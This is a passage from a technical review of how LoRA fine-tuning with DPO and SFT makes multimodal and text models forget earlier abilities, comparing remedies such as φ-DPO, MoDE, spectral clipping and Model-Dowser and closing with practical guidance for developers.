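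Yet when the model was trained on Welsh first, the scores for knowledge and objects barely changed. These tests compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model can rank the right answer first even if it would never write any of them. Much of the model's English ability had therefore survived, and training on medical abstracts made it usable again. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar recovery after training on medical images. In the reverse order, the scores for knowledge and objects fell after the image run, but the final run on Welsh mostly restored them.

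The first task did not recover in the same way. Welsh perplexity ended at 40.80, almost exactly where it had been before any training. When medical training came first, medical perplexity ended at 10.91, keeping about 46% of the original improvement from 12.8 to 8.67. That figure may overstate how much of the medical training survived, since Welsh training alone had lowered medical perplexity to 12.07. Briefly retraining on Welsh could help show whether it was lost, because a model that retained some Welsh should relearn it faster than the base model learned it.

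Training on text damaged the model's image style much less than training on images damaged its text. Colasurdo and colleagues measured the distance between the generated pictures and real anime images, which was about 0.24 for the base model. In the order that began with Welsh, the image run reduced this distance to 0.132, and the medical run then raised it only to 0.151.

The total size of the weight change doesn't explain the collapse. After training on Welsh and images, the adapter's change was 2.76% as large as the original weights. After the medical run it was larger, at 3.33%, even though the model's English had recovered by then.

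#### A lower learning rate and a text anchor

Each run restarted at the full learning rate, which might have caused the damage. To check, the researchers repeated the image run after Welsh at one fifth of the rate, and Welsh perplexity rose to 669 instead of 4,634. Perplexity is an exponential measure, so this overstates the improvement. Measured by average log-probability per token, the run at the lower rate still did 69% as much damage. The model also failed to learn the anime style, since the distance from real anime images was 0.26, no better than the base model's.

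The other control tested whether the text collapsed because nothing in the image training restrained it. The loss for an image run can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{image}}\,\text{KL}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_{\text{text}}\,\text{KL}_{\text{text}}.$$

$\text{CE}_{\text{image}}$ is the ordinary training error on image tokens. Each KL term penalizes divergence from the base model, whose predictions the researchers computed by switching the adapter off. In the original runs, $\lambda_{\text{image}}$ was 0.5 and $\lambda_{\text{text}}$ was 0, so the loss did not penalize drift in the text predictions. For the control, they set $\lambda_{\text{text}}$ to 1 and computed the text term on English Wikipedia articles.

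This "anchor" kept English perplexity at 13.53, close to the base model's 13.71, and the model learned the anime style as well as before. Much of the forgetting therefore came from the lack of constraints on text. The evidence is clearest for text like the anchor's, because the anchor and the English test both used Wikipedia articles.

Welsh perplexity still rose to 168.8. The anchor pulled the model toward the base model, which was poor at Welsh, so it could not preserve what the model had learned in the first run. That pull doesn't explain why Welsh ended up four times worse than in the base model. A likely reason is that the anchor text was all in English and did not directly limit changes to the model's Welsh predictions.

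#### What the collapse says about delay

These experiments show that a safe first run doesn't guarantee a safe second one, even with the same adapter, rank and settings. They don't strictly test whether adapters delay forgetting, because they don't show whether a fully fine-tuned Janus-Pro would have collapsed sooner, later or not at all.

They also come from one model, and most of the runs used a single random seed. The researchers repeated the image run in each order. In the repeats, English perplexity rose to 270 after Welsh, compared with 230 the first time, and to 1,679 after medicine, compared with 1,950. The collapse therefore seems real, though the exact numbers vary.

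The image run always came second, so it's unclear whether the switch from text to images caused the collapse or any second run would have. Because the study trained one adapter throughout, it also can't separate the effect of reusing an adapter from that of accumulating changes to the model.

Reassuring results from single runs of preference training call for some caution. Rao and Rachuri found that DPO on image generation barely affected Janus-Pro's understanding, but they started from an unmodified model. The result might be different if the model had already learned preferences about its written answers.

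### Preference training in two stages

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, on preference data. They used DPO to train it on one kind of preference and then on another, updating the same rank-32 LoRA adapter in both stages. The reference model in the second stage was the model from the end of the first, so DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference didn't pull the model back to its state before the first stage.

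They used four datasets and tried both orders in each. To measure a preference, they computed the margin $\beta\{h(y_w) - h(y_l)\}$, always with the base model as reference. The margin is positive if training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. The table shows the average margin for the first preference after each stage, then the percentage of pairs with a positive margin, where 50% would mean no overall shift from the base model.

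| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | Margin | Pairs with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
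| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

In HH-RLHF, the margin for the earlier preference fell by 23.6% in one training order and 68.8% in the other. In UltraFeedback, it rose in both. The two UltraFeedback preferences seem to reward similar answers, since training on either one alone also greatly improved the other.

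The average margin can be misleading. For helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, it nearly doubled while the share of pairs with a positive margin fell by almost ten percentage points. A minority of pairs with very large margins probably raised the average. Measured by the share of pairs with a positive margin, the second stage erased between a sixth and two thirds of the earlier gain in five of the eight cases. The share did not fall back to 50% in any of the five.

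Even with an adapter, one stage of preference training was sometimes enough to cause damage. After training on harmlessness alone in HH-RLHF, only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs had a positive margin, so the model had moved away from the more helpful answer in most of them. Training on helpfulness alone had a similar effect on harmlessness, with 41.1% of those pairs having a positive margin.

Conflicting gradients from the two preferences probably didn't cause these losses. During the second stage, the gradients were close to orthogonal in every case. Noise may hide a mild conflict, as with the Janus-Pro gradients, but there was no sign of a strong one.

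Bhandari and colleagues also report that the second stage moved the adapter's weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their size. This may be a large change compared with what the adapter had learned in stage one, because the size includes the random values that LoRA's matrix $A$ starts with. With a common default for those values, each of the adapter's 224 $A$ matrices contributes about $32/3$ to the squared size, where 32 is the rank. The expected starting size is then $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} \approx 48.9$. The measured sizes after stage one were between 48.8 and 49.4, so almost all of the measured size is probably left over from the random start.

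The study used one seed and didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Its results support the claim that an adapter can lose preferences in later stages, but not that such losses are inevitable or that LoRA only delays forgetting that full fine-tuning would cause sooner. The study measured only preferences, so it can't show whether the two stages damaged skills such as mathematics.

### Retinas first, pathology second

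A vision-language model also lost much of what it had learned through LoRA when it was trained on a second task. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to answer questions about retinal photographs and then about pathology images, using supervised data rather than preferences.

After training on the second task, the model with ordinary LoRA had lost over half of its accuracy on the retina questions. A version that splits the adapter into several small parts and chooses among them for each input lost over 20%, and the researchers' own variant of that approach lost about 5%. Training on the second task took up to 15 passes through the data, many more than most preference training uses.

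The large spread shows that the adapter's design matters, and that freezing the original weights isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting. But the test had no fully fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether ordinary LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning would have. Some of the loss could also come from a change in how the model phrases its answers.

### Is a new adapter safer than a reused one?

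The algebra of LoRA gives a reason to suspect that reusing an adapter makes forgetting worse. Leaving out the constant $\alpha/r$, a training step that changes $B$ by $\Delta B$ and $A$ by $\Delta A$ turns the correction into

$$(B + \Delta B)(A + \Delta A) = BA + \Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

In a new adapter, $B$ starts at zero, so the term $B\,\Delta A$ is zero at the first step. In a reused adapter, $B$ already contains output directions learned in the previous stage. Changing $A$ can then activate those directions for inputs that never used them, or stop activating them for inputs that need them. This might have contributed to the collapse of Janus-Pro's text, although Colasurdo and colleagues did not test it.

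An early observation is consistent with this. In *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings*, Glória-Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) used SFT and then DPO to train text-only models to guide people through recipes. For DPO, they compared two approaches on two of the models: continuing with the SFT adapter, or merging it into the weights and starting a new one. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the model's wording matches reference answers.

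| Model | After SFT | After DPO, same adapter | After DPO, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 66.53 | 56.72 | 59.97 |
| DollyV2 3B | 69.05 | 53.39 | 63.22 |

DPO lowered the score whether it reused the SFT adapter or trained a new one, but with a new adapter the drop was about a third smaller for OPT and almost two thirds smaller for DollyV2. Lower scores don't necessarily mean worse answers, since GPT-4 preferred the DPO models' replies to the SFT models'. The two setups may also have differed in DPO's reference model. Glória-Silva and colleagues used the frozen weights as the reference. If they also did so when reusing the adapter, the reference was the model from before SFT, whereas with a new adapter it already included SFT.

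Qiao and Mahdavi (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Merge before Forget*, again with a text-only model and supervised data. They trained Llama 2 7B on sequences of tasks, either training the same adapter on every task or freezing each adapter and adding a new one for the next task. The table shows average scores across all the tasks at the end of training. The last column is for a model that learned all the tasks together, so it had no earlier tasks to forget.

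| Series of tasks | One adapter retrained | New adapter for each task | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short series of classification tasks | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.9 |
| 15 language tasks | 68.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Varied tasks with written instructions | 22.6 | 23.8 | 45.2 |

New adapters did slightly better in all three series, but they closed only 5% to 40% of the gap to training on all the tasks together. The old adapters were frozen but stayed active, and their corrections were added to those of the new ones. A new adapter can therefore disrupt an old task without changing the old adapter's weights.

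A fresh start can even hurt performance if the developer later combines the adapters. Qiao and Mahdavi also developed a method that merges each new adapter into a single shared one. It scored 74.8% on the 15 tasks when each task started from the previous adapter, compared with 59.6% from a fresh start. The method averages the $B$ matrices but keeps only the latest $A$, so the old parts of $B$ probably stop working properly when the new $A$ is unrelated to the one they were trained with.

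Reusing the same adapter can't fully explain forgetting over several stages, since Shuttleworth and colleagues started a new adapter for every task and RoBERTa still lost performance on earlier tasks faster than with full fine-tuning. It is still unclear how much reuse contributed to Janus-Pro's collapse. Repeating the Welsh and image runs, but merging the adapter and starting a new one in between, would show this.

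## Which changes to training protect earlier abilities?

Several changes to training have reduced forgetting in multimodal models, but nearly all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. The main exception is φ-DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, though these don't record human preferences. Switching an adapter off is the only method that rules out forgetting completely, and it does so only for the prompts on which the adapter is off.

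Earlier sections described simpler remedies: fewer and better-chosen preference pairs, answers sampled from the model itself, more varied data and a lower learning rate. Balancing the gradients of two tasks helped Janus-Pro only a little, while an anchor on English text preserved its English. The methods below change the reference model, give each modality its own weights, or limit how much training can alter the model.

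### φ-DPO: the previous model as the reference

φ-DPO adapts DPO to continual learning, which means learning one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, used it to train LLaVA-1.5 7B with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The reference model moves forward with each task. When the model learns its third task, for example, the reference is the model that has already learned the first two.

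The loss for task $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_t(y_w \mid x) \;-\; (1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p\,\big], \qquad p = \sigma\big(\beta\{h(y_w) - h(y_l)\}\big),$$

where each log-ratio $h$ compares the model in training, $\pi_t$, with the previous one, $\pi_{t-1}$. The first term is ordinary SFT on the correct answer. The second is DPO's loss multiplied by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, so setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives plain DPO.

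The preferred answer in each pair comes from the benchmark rather than from human judgments of taste. For each training question, a language model wrote a plausible alternative with subtle flaws, and human annotators checked that it was worse. Truong and colleagues call the preferred answers "well-retained" and the rejected ones "forgotten", but both belong to the task the model is learning. A wrong answer about a driving scene contains no information about what the model has forgotten about satellite images, so any protection of earlier tasks must be indirect.

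Truong and colleagues explain this protection with two bounds on how far the model moves from its predecessor. In the first, the KL divergence is at least $(\log 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}})^2/C$ for a constant $C$. This bound is zero when the models are identical, because the loss is then $\log 2$, and it rises as the loss falls from there. A small loss therefore requires the models to differ, whereas Truong and colleagues conclude that it keeps them close. In the second bound, the divergence is at most a constant times the loss. With fixed constants, both bounds can hold only if the loss never gets close to zero. The support for φ-DPO therefore comes from its experimental results.

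#### The correction for unbalanced data

Truong and colleagues added the factor $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ because some topics have far more training examples than others and so dominate the average gradient. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, biology and physics have many more examples than grammar.

Once the model has learned a pair, $p$ is close to 1 and the factor is close to zero. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient weight of $\beta(1-p)^{\gamma}\big[(1-p) - \gamma\, p \log p\big]$ for the pair. (The paper has a plus sign before the last term, which would make the weight negative for many pairs.) With $\gamma$ at 2, a pair at $p = 0.9$ has about 1% of the weight of a new pair at $p = 0.5$, compared with 20% under plain DPO.

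The correction responds to how well the model has learned a pair, not to how rare its topic is, so it helps rare topics only if the model learns them more slowly. The main results give one score for each broad domain, so they don't show whether rare topics gained the most. The factor may also reduce forgetting simply because it makes DPO's weights shrink faster, so that pairs the model has already learned stop changing it sooner. Zhang, Cai and colleagues argued that these weights otherwise shrink too slowly.

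#### Results against LoRA and plain DPO

The table shows average accuracy when the model learned five subjects in turn: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. Distillation, in the second row, penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of its previous version.

| Training, all with LoRA | Right after each subject | After all five | Change on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
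| SFT only | 65.0 | 53.0 | −15.0 |
| Distillation | 71.4 | 69.2 | −2.7 |
| Plain DPO | 72.8 | 71.7 | −1.3 |
| φ-DPO | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.4 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting already appears with distillation. The distilled model also learned the new subjects about six points better than the SFT model. This is odd because distillation holds a model near its previous state, so the SFT run may have differed in other ways. The comparison between plain DPO and φ-DPO is more informative. φ-DPO learned slightly more and forgot less than plain DPO.

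The same study provides rare evidence on how $\beta$ affects forgetting in a multimodal model. When Truong and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, φ-DPO's forgetting fell from 2.7 points to 0.4, while accuracy right after training on each subject fell from 75.4% to 74.3%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduced forgetting only slightly further, to 0.3 points, and lowered accuracy to 72.1%.

φ-DPO requires a copy of the previous model and a checked wrong answer for every question. The main experiments measured forgetting only on subjects in the training sequence and didn't include full fine-tuning. They leave open whether the method protects text-only skills, or whether it works as well with pairs that reflect people's preferences.

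### Separate adapters inside a unified model

Another approach is to give each modality its own trainable weights. *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models* (Wei, Munir and Marculescu, 2025) does this in Chameleon with a method called MoDE (modality-decoupled experts), which freezes the original weights and trains LoRA adapters. Text tokens pass through several adapters, and a small router sets each adapter's contribution for each token. Image tokens pass through a separate adapter.

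Giving text and images separate weights stops a training step on text from raising the image loss, as long as that loss doesn't depend on the text adapters. It may depend on them when the model generates a picture from a text prompt. If the prompt passes through the text adapters, training them can change the picture.

MoDE also uses distillation to protect image generation. It penalizes the image adapter when the adapter's next-token predictions on a sample of web images diverge from the original model's.

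Wei and colleagues trained Chameleon on five sets of image questions, one after another, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no preference data. The table shows averages over three runs. FID measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, and lower is better.

| Training | FID | Final accuracy on the five tasks | Points lost on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 22.5 | – |
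| One LoRA adapter | 56.1 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| Several LoRA adapters shared by text and images | 65.2 | 33.0 | 30.8 |
| MoDE's text adapters only | 51.3 | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Full MoDE | 53.7 | 33.5 | 26.0 |

Using several adapters without separating the modalities reduced image quality. MoDE kept image quality close to the original, but leaving out the image adapter preserved it even better. The image adapter slightly improved understanding.

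MoDE did much less to stop one image task from displacing another. Accuracy on ImageNet reached 80.7% and then fell to 14.7%, slightly below where it had started. Wei and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so some of this loss may reflect a change in answer format. The method also requires extra adapters, a router and running the frozen model for distillation.

In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when they trained four unified models with LoRA and no preference data. They taught each model to draw 19 new visual concepts, one after another, from a few pictures each. The training lowered understanding by 3.6 points in Chameleon, which shares all its weights between modalities. It had almost no effect on understanding in Janus-Pro, which has separate image encoders, and none in BAGEL, where the adapter changed only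 weights used for generation.

The models learned all 19 concepts in a single adapter, and by the end their scores for how well pictures matched the first concept had fallen by between 84% and 90%. BAGEL's score fell from 0.81 to 0.09, even though BAGEL separates the modalities more than the other models do. The result doesn't show how much a new adapter for each concept would have helped.

Completely separating the weights may also be unnecessary. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) compared several ways of splitting the weights of Janus-Pro. Overall, the results favored sharing the attention matrices and separating only the feed-forward ones. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-OneVision forgot far less when they trained only its attention matrices.

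### Phi-4-Multimodal: an adapter for each kind of input

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes text, images and speech but produces only text. Microsoft finished training a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, froze it, and then trained one LoRA adapter for images and another for speech, each with its own encoder and projector. The vision adapter has 370 million parameters, nearly a tenth as many as the language model.

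When a prompt contains only text, the model runs without either adapter, so its answers are the same as the original language model's. The design therefore prevents training on images or speech from damaging text-only arithmetic, coding or translation.

The guarantee that comes from freezing the backbone doesn't cover prompts with an image. If a user photographs an algebra problem, the vision adapter is on and may weaken the model's algebra. Freezing the backbone also doesn't protect what the vision adapter has already learned. When Microsoft later retrained that adapter on spoken questions about images, it mixed in earlier kinds of language and vision data to maintain performance.

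Phi-4-Multimodal's design also prevents useful transfer. When Li and colleagues trained LLaVA on preferences about images, its text-only answers improved as well. The same training would leave Phi-4-Multimodal's text-only answers unchanged.

Microsoft reports that its adapter-based model averages 72.0 on 15 image and video benchmarks, compared with 68.7 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 73.3 for the 7B version. The models differ in backbone and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's effect. Microsoft used supervised data for the vision and speech stages, and used 300,000 preference pairs only for a separate, experimental text-only model.

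### Limiting how far training moves the model

LoRA's rank does not limit the size of the change to a weight matrix. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, added a limit on size. They write the adapter's correction as

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

and after each training step they reset any strength $s_i$ above a cap $\bar\sigma$ to the cap. The cap is a chosen quantile of the strengths in the original weight matrix. A penalty keeps the directions close to orthogonal, so no single direction can exceed the cap by combining several terms. A cap of this kind should also weaken the strong new directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting.

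Wi and Park used SFT to train text-only models on common-sense questions. The table compares accuracy on those questions with perplexity (lower is better) on general web text.

| Model | Questions, LoRA | Questions, with clipping | Perplexity before training | Perplexity, LoRA | Perplexity, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 74.7 | 79.4 | 7.58 | 10.54 | 9.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 81.0 | 7.61 | 15.26 | 10.71 |

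The models with clipping learned more and forgot less. Clipping reduced the loss in average log-probability by about half for Llama 2 and by a third for LLaMA.

Clipping accounts for only part of the improvement. Wi and Park also tested the new form of the adapter on the small RoBERTa model with its orthogonality penalty but without clipping. After training on movie reviews, this version kept 49.7% accuracy on text like the pretraining data, compared with 32.4% for ordinary LoRA and 51.3% for the full method. Clipping therefore added less than a tenth of the improvement over LoRA. After training on paraphrases, clipping added about half.

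A cap also can't prevent every harmful behavior. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of strength 0.1 was enough to change the model's behavior. If that matrix's entries were random with a typical size of 0.02, its median strength would be about 1, so a cap at the median would allow corrections of ten times that strength. Clipping adds little computation, so it is easy to try with DPO, but Wi and Park didn't test it on preference data or images.

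#### LLaVAFlow

*LLaVAFlow* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits changes in how LLaVA-1.5 processes images and text together. For each example, a small module compares the vectors that enter the language backbone with those that leave it. The module runs on both the frozen original model and the model in training, and an extra loss is designed to maximize the information shared between the two sets of comparisons. This constraint is looser than requiring the two models to give identical predictions.

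The model was trained with LoRA on either science questions or image captions. "Old tests" is the average score on four other sets of image questions. The original model averaged 61.1 on these. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100.

| New task | Rank | Old tests, LoRA | Old tests, LLaVAFlow | New task, LoRA | New task, LLaVAFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
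| Science questions | 32 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Science questions | 64 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| Captions | 32 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 128.5 | 130.0 |
| Captions | 64 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 128.1 | 129.3 |

LLaVAFlow improved learning in all four cases, but it recovered only part of the earlier abilities lost during LoRA training. Reducing the LoRA rank from 64 to 32 usually protected those abilities more than adding LLaVAFlow did.

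Other methods in the same study preserved more of the earlier abilities. LLaVA-KD, a more conventional form of distillation, scored 59.6 on the old tests after rank-64 training on captions, but lost about two points on the new task. LoRASculpt, which prunes the adapter during training, scored 60.7 without losing any points on the new task. But after training on science questions, it scored only 52.8 on the old tests, worse than ordinary LoRA. No method was best in every case, so developers need to test a remedy on their own data.

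LLaVAFlow's overhead comes from its small module and from running a frozen copy of the model. DPO already runs a frozen reference model, so the added overhead there might be modest, though Yuan and colleagues used only supervised data.

#### Model-Dowser

In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) limit which weights can change, without using an adapter. They score each weight by multiplying its size, the strength of its usual input and the sensitivity of the model's output to its part of the network. To estimate these quantities without the original training data, they have the model generate prompts from random tokens. They then freeze the highest-scoring 90% of weights and train the rest.

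An experiment on NVILA-Lite 2B, a small vision-language model, compared this method with ordinary training and with choosing weights at random. The new task was recognizing objects in artistic images.

| Weights trained | Old tests | New task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.8 | 92.3 |
| Random 10% | 54.5 | 90.7 |
| 10% chosen by Model-Dowser | 56.6 | 90.5 |
| Random 50% | 39.2 | 92.2 |
| 50% chosen by Model-Dowser | 47.5 | 92.2 |

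Most of the protection came from training fewer weights, since training a random 10% worked almost as well as training the selected 10%. Careful selection mattered more when half the weights could change. All the runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is 20 times the rate at which Li, Zhang and colleagues saw little forgetting with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

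Model-Dowser requires one round of scoring before training. It also needs about as much memory as ordinary fine-tuning, so it lacks the memory savings that lead many teams to choose LoRA. Hwang and colleagues used no preference data.

### How the remedies compare

The table includes the main remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Abilities it helped to protect | Main cost | Evidence from preference data? |
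|---|---|---|---|
| φ-DPO | Earlier image tasks | Previous model and checked wrong answers | Pairs of correct and flawed answers |
| MoDE | Image generation | Extra adapters, router and distillation | No |
| Separate adapter per modality | All text-only abilities | More weights, and no transfer to text-only prompts | No |
| Spectral clipping | Prediction of general text | A little extra computation | No |
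| LLaVAFlow | Other image questions | Frozen copy and a small module | No |
| Model-Dowser | Other image questions | More memory than LoRA | No |
| Fewer, selected pairs | Text-only mathematics and instruction following | Scoring the pairs before training | Yes, with text-only models |
| Lower learning rate | Other image questions | May learn too little from a small dataset | Little direct evidence |
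| More varied data | Questions that need different kinds of answer | Collecting and training on the data | Little direct evidence |
| Text anchor | Ordinary English text | Extra text and a frozen copy | No |

The experiments on these methods used different starting models and different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. A developer could combine several of the methods, such as selected pairs, a modest learning rate and a text anchor in the same DPO run, though no experiment described here tried that combination.

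### A worked choice for DPO with LoRA

Suppose a developer has a vision-language model that reads documents, solves math problems and refuses dangerous requests. The developer has 5,000 preference pairs about accurate image descriptions and plans to add a second set about safety later.

#### What to hold fixed

Developers should freeze the image encoder and projector and train an adapter only on the language backbone. This advice is based on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where Zhu and colleagues found that training the image encoder lowered performance on old tests more than it improved performance on new tasks. An adapter rank of 32 or lower is a reasonable starting point, also based on SFT results.

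The reference model should be a copy of the model from just before this training stage. Truong and colleagues did this with φ-DPO and Bhandari and colleagues with ordinary preferences, but neither study compared it with using an older reference model. A $\beta$ of 0.1 is a sensible first choice because it gave φ-DPO a good balance, although φ-DPO's training pairs marked correctness rather than ordinary preferences.

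The evidence for keeping training short is more direct for preference data. Kim and colleagues' medical models got worse on a fourth pass through the data, so the developer should save and test the model after each pass and stop by the third. DPO experiments with text-only models suggest that it is also worth trying a selected subset of the preference pairs first.

All 5,000 prompts ask for descriptions, so the developer should add other kinds of prompts, including some without images. Kwai's team did this in its preference data, but the evidence that variety reduces forgetting comes from SFT. The evidence for the text anchor that Colasurdo and colleagues tested also comes from SFT.

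#### What to test after each stage

The first test is whether the model learned anything. The developer should measure invented objects, missing objects and answer length on new photographs.

Tests of old abilities should include:

- text-only mathematics and precise instructions, which suffered most when Kim, Lian and colleagues used DPO on a text-only model;
- reading text in images and answering short visual questions, since multimodal DPO has sometimes lowered both;
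- refusals of dangerous requests and any other earlier preferences, because later DPO stages have weakened earlier ones;
- freely written answers as well as multiple choice, because Janus-Pro could still pick correct answers after SFT when it could no longer write.

In Wang, Chen and colleagues' SFT experiments, the models usually forgot most on the tasks where earlier training had helped most, so recently learned abilities deserve extra attention.

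To detect small losses, the developer should compare the model's individual answers with those it gave just before the training stage. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The score falls by two points, with a standard error of about one point. If the developer instead treats the two scores as independent, and both are near 70%, the standard error is about two points and the same loss looks like noise.

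#### When to start a new adapter

The safety data teaches a different preference, so it needs a new adapter. The developer can merge the first adapter into the weights, save the result and use it as the new reference model. New adapters did somewhat better than reused ones in text-only DPO and SFT, but they did not prevent forgetting.

If the new data instead contains more pairs about image descriptions, it would be safer to return to the model from before the first stage and train it on all the pairs together. This advice is based on results from SFT, where training on all tasks at once did better than training on them in sequence.

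If text-only answers must not change at all, the developer should keep the adapters separate and switch them off for prompts without images. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching the adapters off restores the original model, whatever the training data. The developer should also freeze the first adapter instead of merging it, because a merged adapter would affect text-only prompts too. The safety training would then not affect text-only requests, so the original model must already refuse the dangerous ones.
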